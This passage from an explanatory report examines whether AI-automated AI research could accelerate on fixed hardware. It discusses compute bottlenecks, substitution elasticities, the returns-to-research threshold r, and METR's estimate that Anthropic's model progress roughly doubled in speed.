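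One of his reasons is that those estimates come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could increase research labor by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's best, and the median answer was six times.

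Davidson also argues that companies would reorganize research around whatever they had plenty of. With abundant labor and few chips, they could design experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early, and concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as fine-tuning or the software around a model. A shortage of compute would block progress only if it blocked all of these routes. He considers it implausible that progress would be capped below ten times today's speed, and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

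That range still allows for a hard limit. At ρ = −0.2, compute hardly matters for the first tenfold increase in labor but matters a great deal by the time labor has grown a thousandfold. Davidson gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Most of his case rests on judgments about what very capable researchers could do, and nobody has measured ρ for AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that one attempt, by Whitfill and Wu, was inconclusive.

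### AI researchers use the same chips

On fixed hardware, running AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments. Suppose the developer with a million H100-class chips gives half of them to research and uses 100,000 of those to run AI researchers. At the speed of the serving chips in the earlier example, those 100,000 chips generate 50 million tokens per second. If each AI researcher writes 50 tokens per second, the developer can run a million of them at once.

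The other 400,000 research chips are available for experiments, which is less than half a chip per AI researcher. If a typical experiment needs 100 chips, only 4,000 can run at once, or one for every 250 AI researchers. The researchers could plan each experiment carefully and analyze every result, but most of them would be waiting for a turn to run their own.

Companies have already started to make this trade. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI did all the research, the best split under the exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 would be 55 percent of research chips for running AI researchers and 45 percent for experiments.

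Better algorithms help with both uses. If a model needs half as much computation to do the same work, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If training becomes twice as efficient, the chips can also run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson considers this a serious flaw in the argument for a hard limit, because the number of experiments is what matters, and it can grow without more chips.

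Experiments may need to grow along with the best models to remain useful. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, acknowledge that once models are far more capable than today's, experiments on a model as weak as GPT-3 may reveal little about them. But they point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Such predictions work best for quantities that change smoothly with scale, such as loss, and are less helpful for methods whose benefits appear only in large models.

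### When progress would feed itself

Eth and Davidson use r to describe whether AI systems doing research could keep accelerating progress on fixed hardware. r is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. They count software as doubled when AI can do as much research as running twice as many copies would have allowed before.

In their simplest example, a set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

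- With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer.
- With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- With r = 3, each doubling takes 37 percent less time.

Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months.

Eth and Davidson cite an estimate for r of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. After allowing for gains that these estimates miss, such as better post-training, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4 for AI. But all the estimates come from periods when computing power was growing, and if that growth caused some of the measured progress, r is lower than estimated.

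The threshold also rises if research needs experiments. Under Cobb-Douglas, doubling AI labor while experiment compute stays constant multiplies research effort by only 2^α, so progress speeds up only if α × r is above 1. With α = 0.55, r has to exceed 1.8. Under CES with ρ = −0.2, r has to exceed 2 at the start, 2.6 once labor has grown tenfold and 5 once it has grown a thousandfold, so an acceleration could start and then stop.

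If the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as the compute needed to run each AI researcher, and experiments stayed just as informative, the two inputs would grow together and the threshold would fall back to 1. Much of the disagreement about fixed hardware is about whether this condition would hold. There is also a risk of counting the benefit twice, because the compute needed per experiment was already falling during the years used to estimate r.

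Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI was to the threshold in 2026. Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They put the first at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the third, Epoch AI's data imply that tripling effective compute raises the capabilities index by about seven points. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each additional point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports puts the gain at about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. That would be about 60 percent of the required gain, though the effect seems to be getting stronger.

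This calculation has the same weakness as the estimates of r, because its first number comes from years when compute was growing rapidly. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the second number may fall if experiments become the bottleneck. They expect AI to help more with some kinds of research than others, which could cause temporary spurts of progress. For example, suppose two parts of a training process each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that part's compute to zero, the whole process would only become twice as efficient.

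### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence about AI's effect on research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR staff worked with the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

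Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a measured speed-up of 1.9-fold in Anthropic's capabilities index, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4-fold. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although it thinks other causes played a larger role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

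That leaves out the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to increase its R&D compute in proportion, because the researchers have more ideas to test. If AI doubles the productivity of research labor and the company doubles its R&D compute, research becomes 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times as fast by his formula. With constant R&D compute, it would be only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast.

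He applies the same split to METR's 80 percent. AI's direct contribution falls to 0.55 × 80 = 44 percent, R&D compute accounts for 36 percent, and other causes account for the remaining 20. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, includes remarks by Anthropic staff that fit this account. One researcher reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on writing code. METR expected no significant shortage of experiment compute in the coming year, and Tadepalli attributes this to Anthropic's ability to add more.

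His argument shows what a sensible company would have done, which may differ from what Anthropic did. It assumes that each additional chip costs about the same as the last. If chips got more expensive as Anthropic added them, or if Anthropic had to take them from paying customers, it would have added fewer, and AI would deserve more of the credit. According to Barlark, AI's share would return to 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic's compute bill rose very quickly in the third quarter of 2026, which fits Tadepalli's account, but the bill also covers training runs and serving customers.

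METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because they answer different questions. If Anthropic expanded its experiments only because it had AI assistance, then AI caused the extra compute as well as the extra labor, and 80 percent could be a fair estimate of AI's total effect. But on fixed hardware, Anthropic would have had the extra labor without the extra compute. Tadepalli's lower figure is the better guide to that case, if his exponents are roughly right.

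### Evidence that would separate labor from compute

The most useful missing figure is how much compute Anthropic has used for experiments each month since March 2024, excluding serving and final training runs. Tadepalli's account requires this compute to have grown faster as model progress sped up. Fast growth alone would not support his account, because experiment compute was already growing fast when progress was slower. If it kept growing at the old rate while the pace of progress doubled, AI labor would be the more likely cause. Anthropic's published compute breakdown covers a single week, so it can't show a change over time.

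A company could also test the effect directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, using AI agents for the extra labor to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Small changes would reveal little about a hard limit, however. With twice the labor and constant compute, the CES formula with a = 0.5 predicts a speed-up of 1.41 for ρ = 0 and 1.38 for ρ = −0.4, and no survey could distinguish the two. With 100 times the labor, it predicts 10 and 3.9. The test would therefore need some teams with very large numbers of AI agents and no additional chips for experiments.

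A developer with good AI agents but a nearly constant stock of chips would provide similar evidence without an experiment. Some Chinese companies may be in that position if export rules keep tightening. If their models began to improve twice as fast without more compute for experiments, and the gains did not come from distilling or copying foreign models, that would suggest AI labor is a good substitute for chips.
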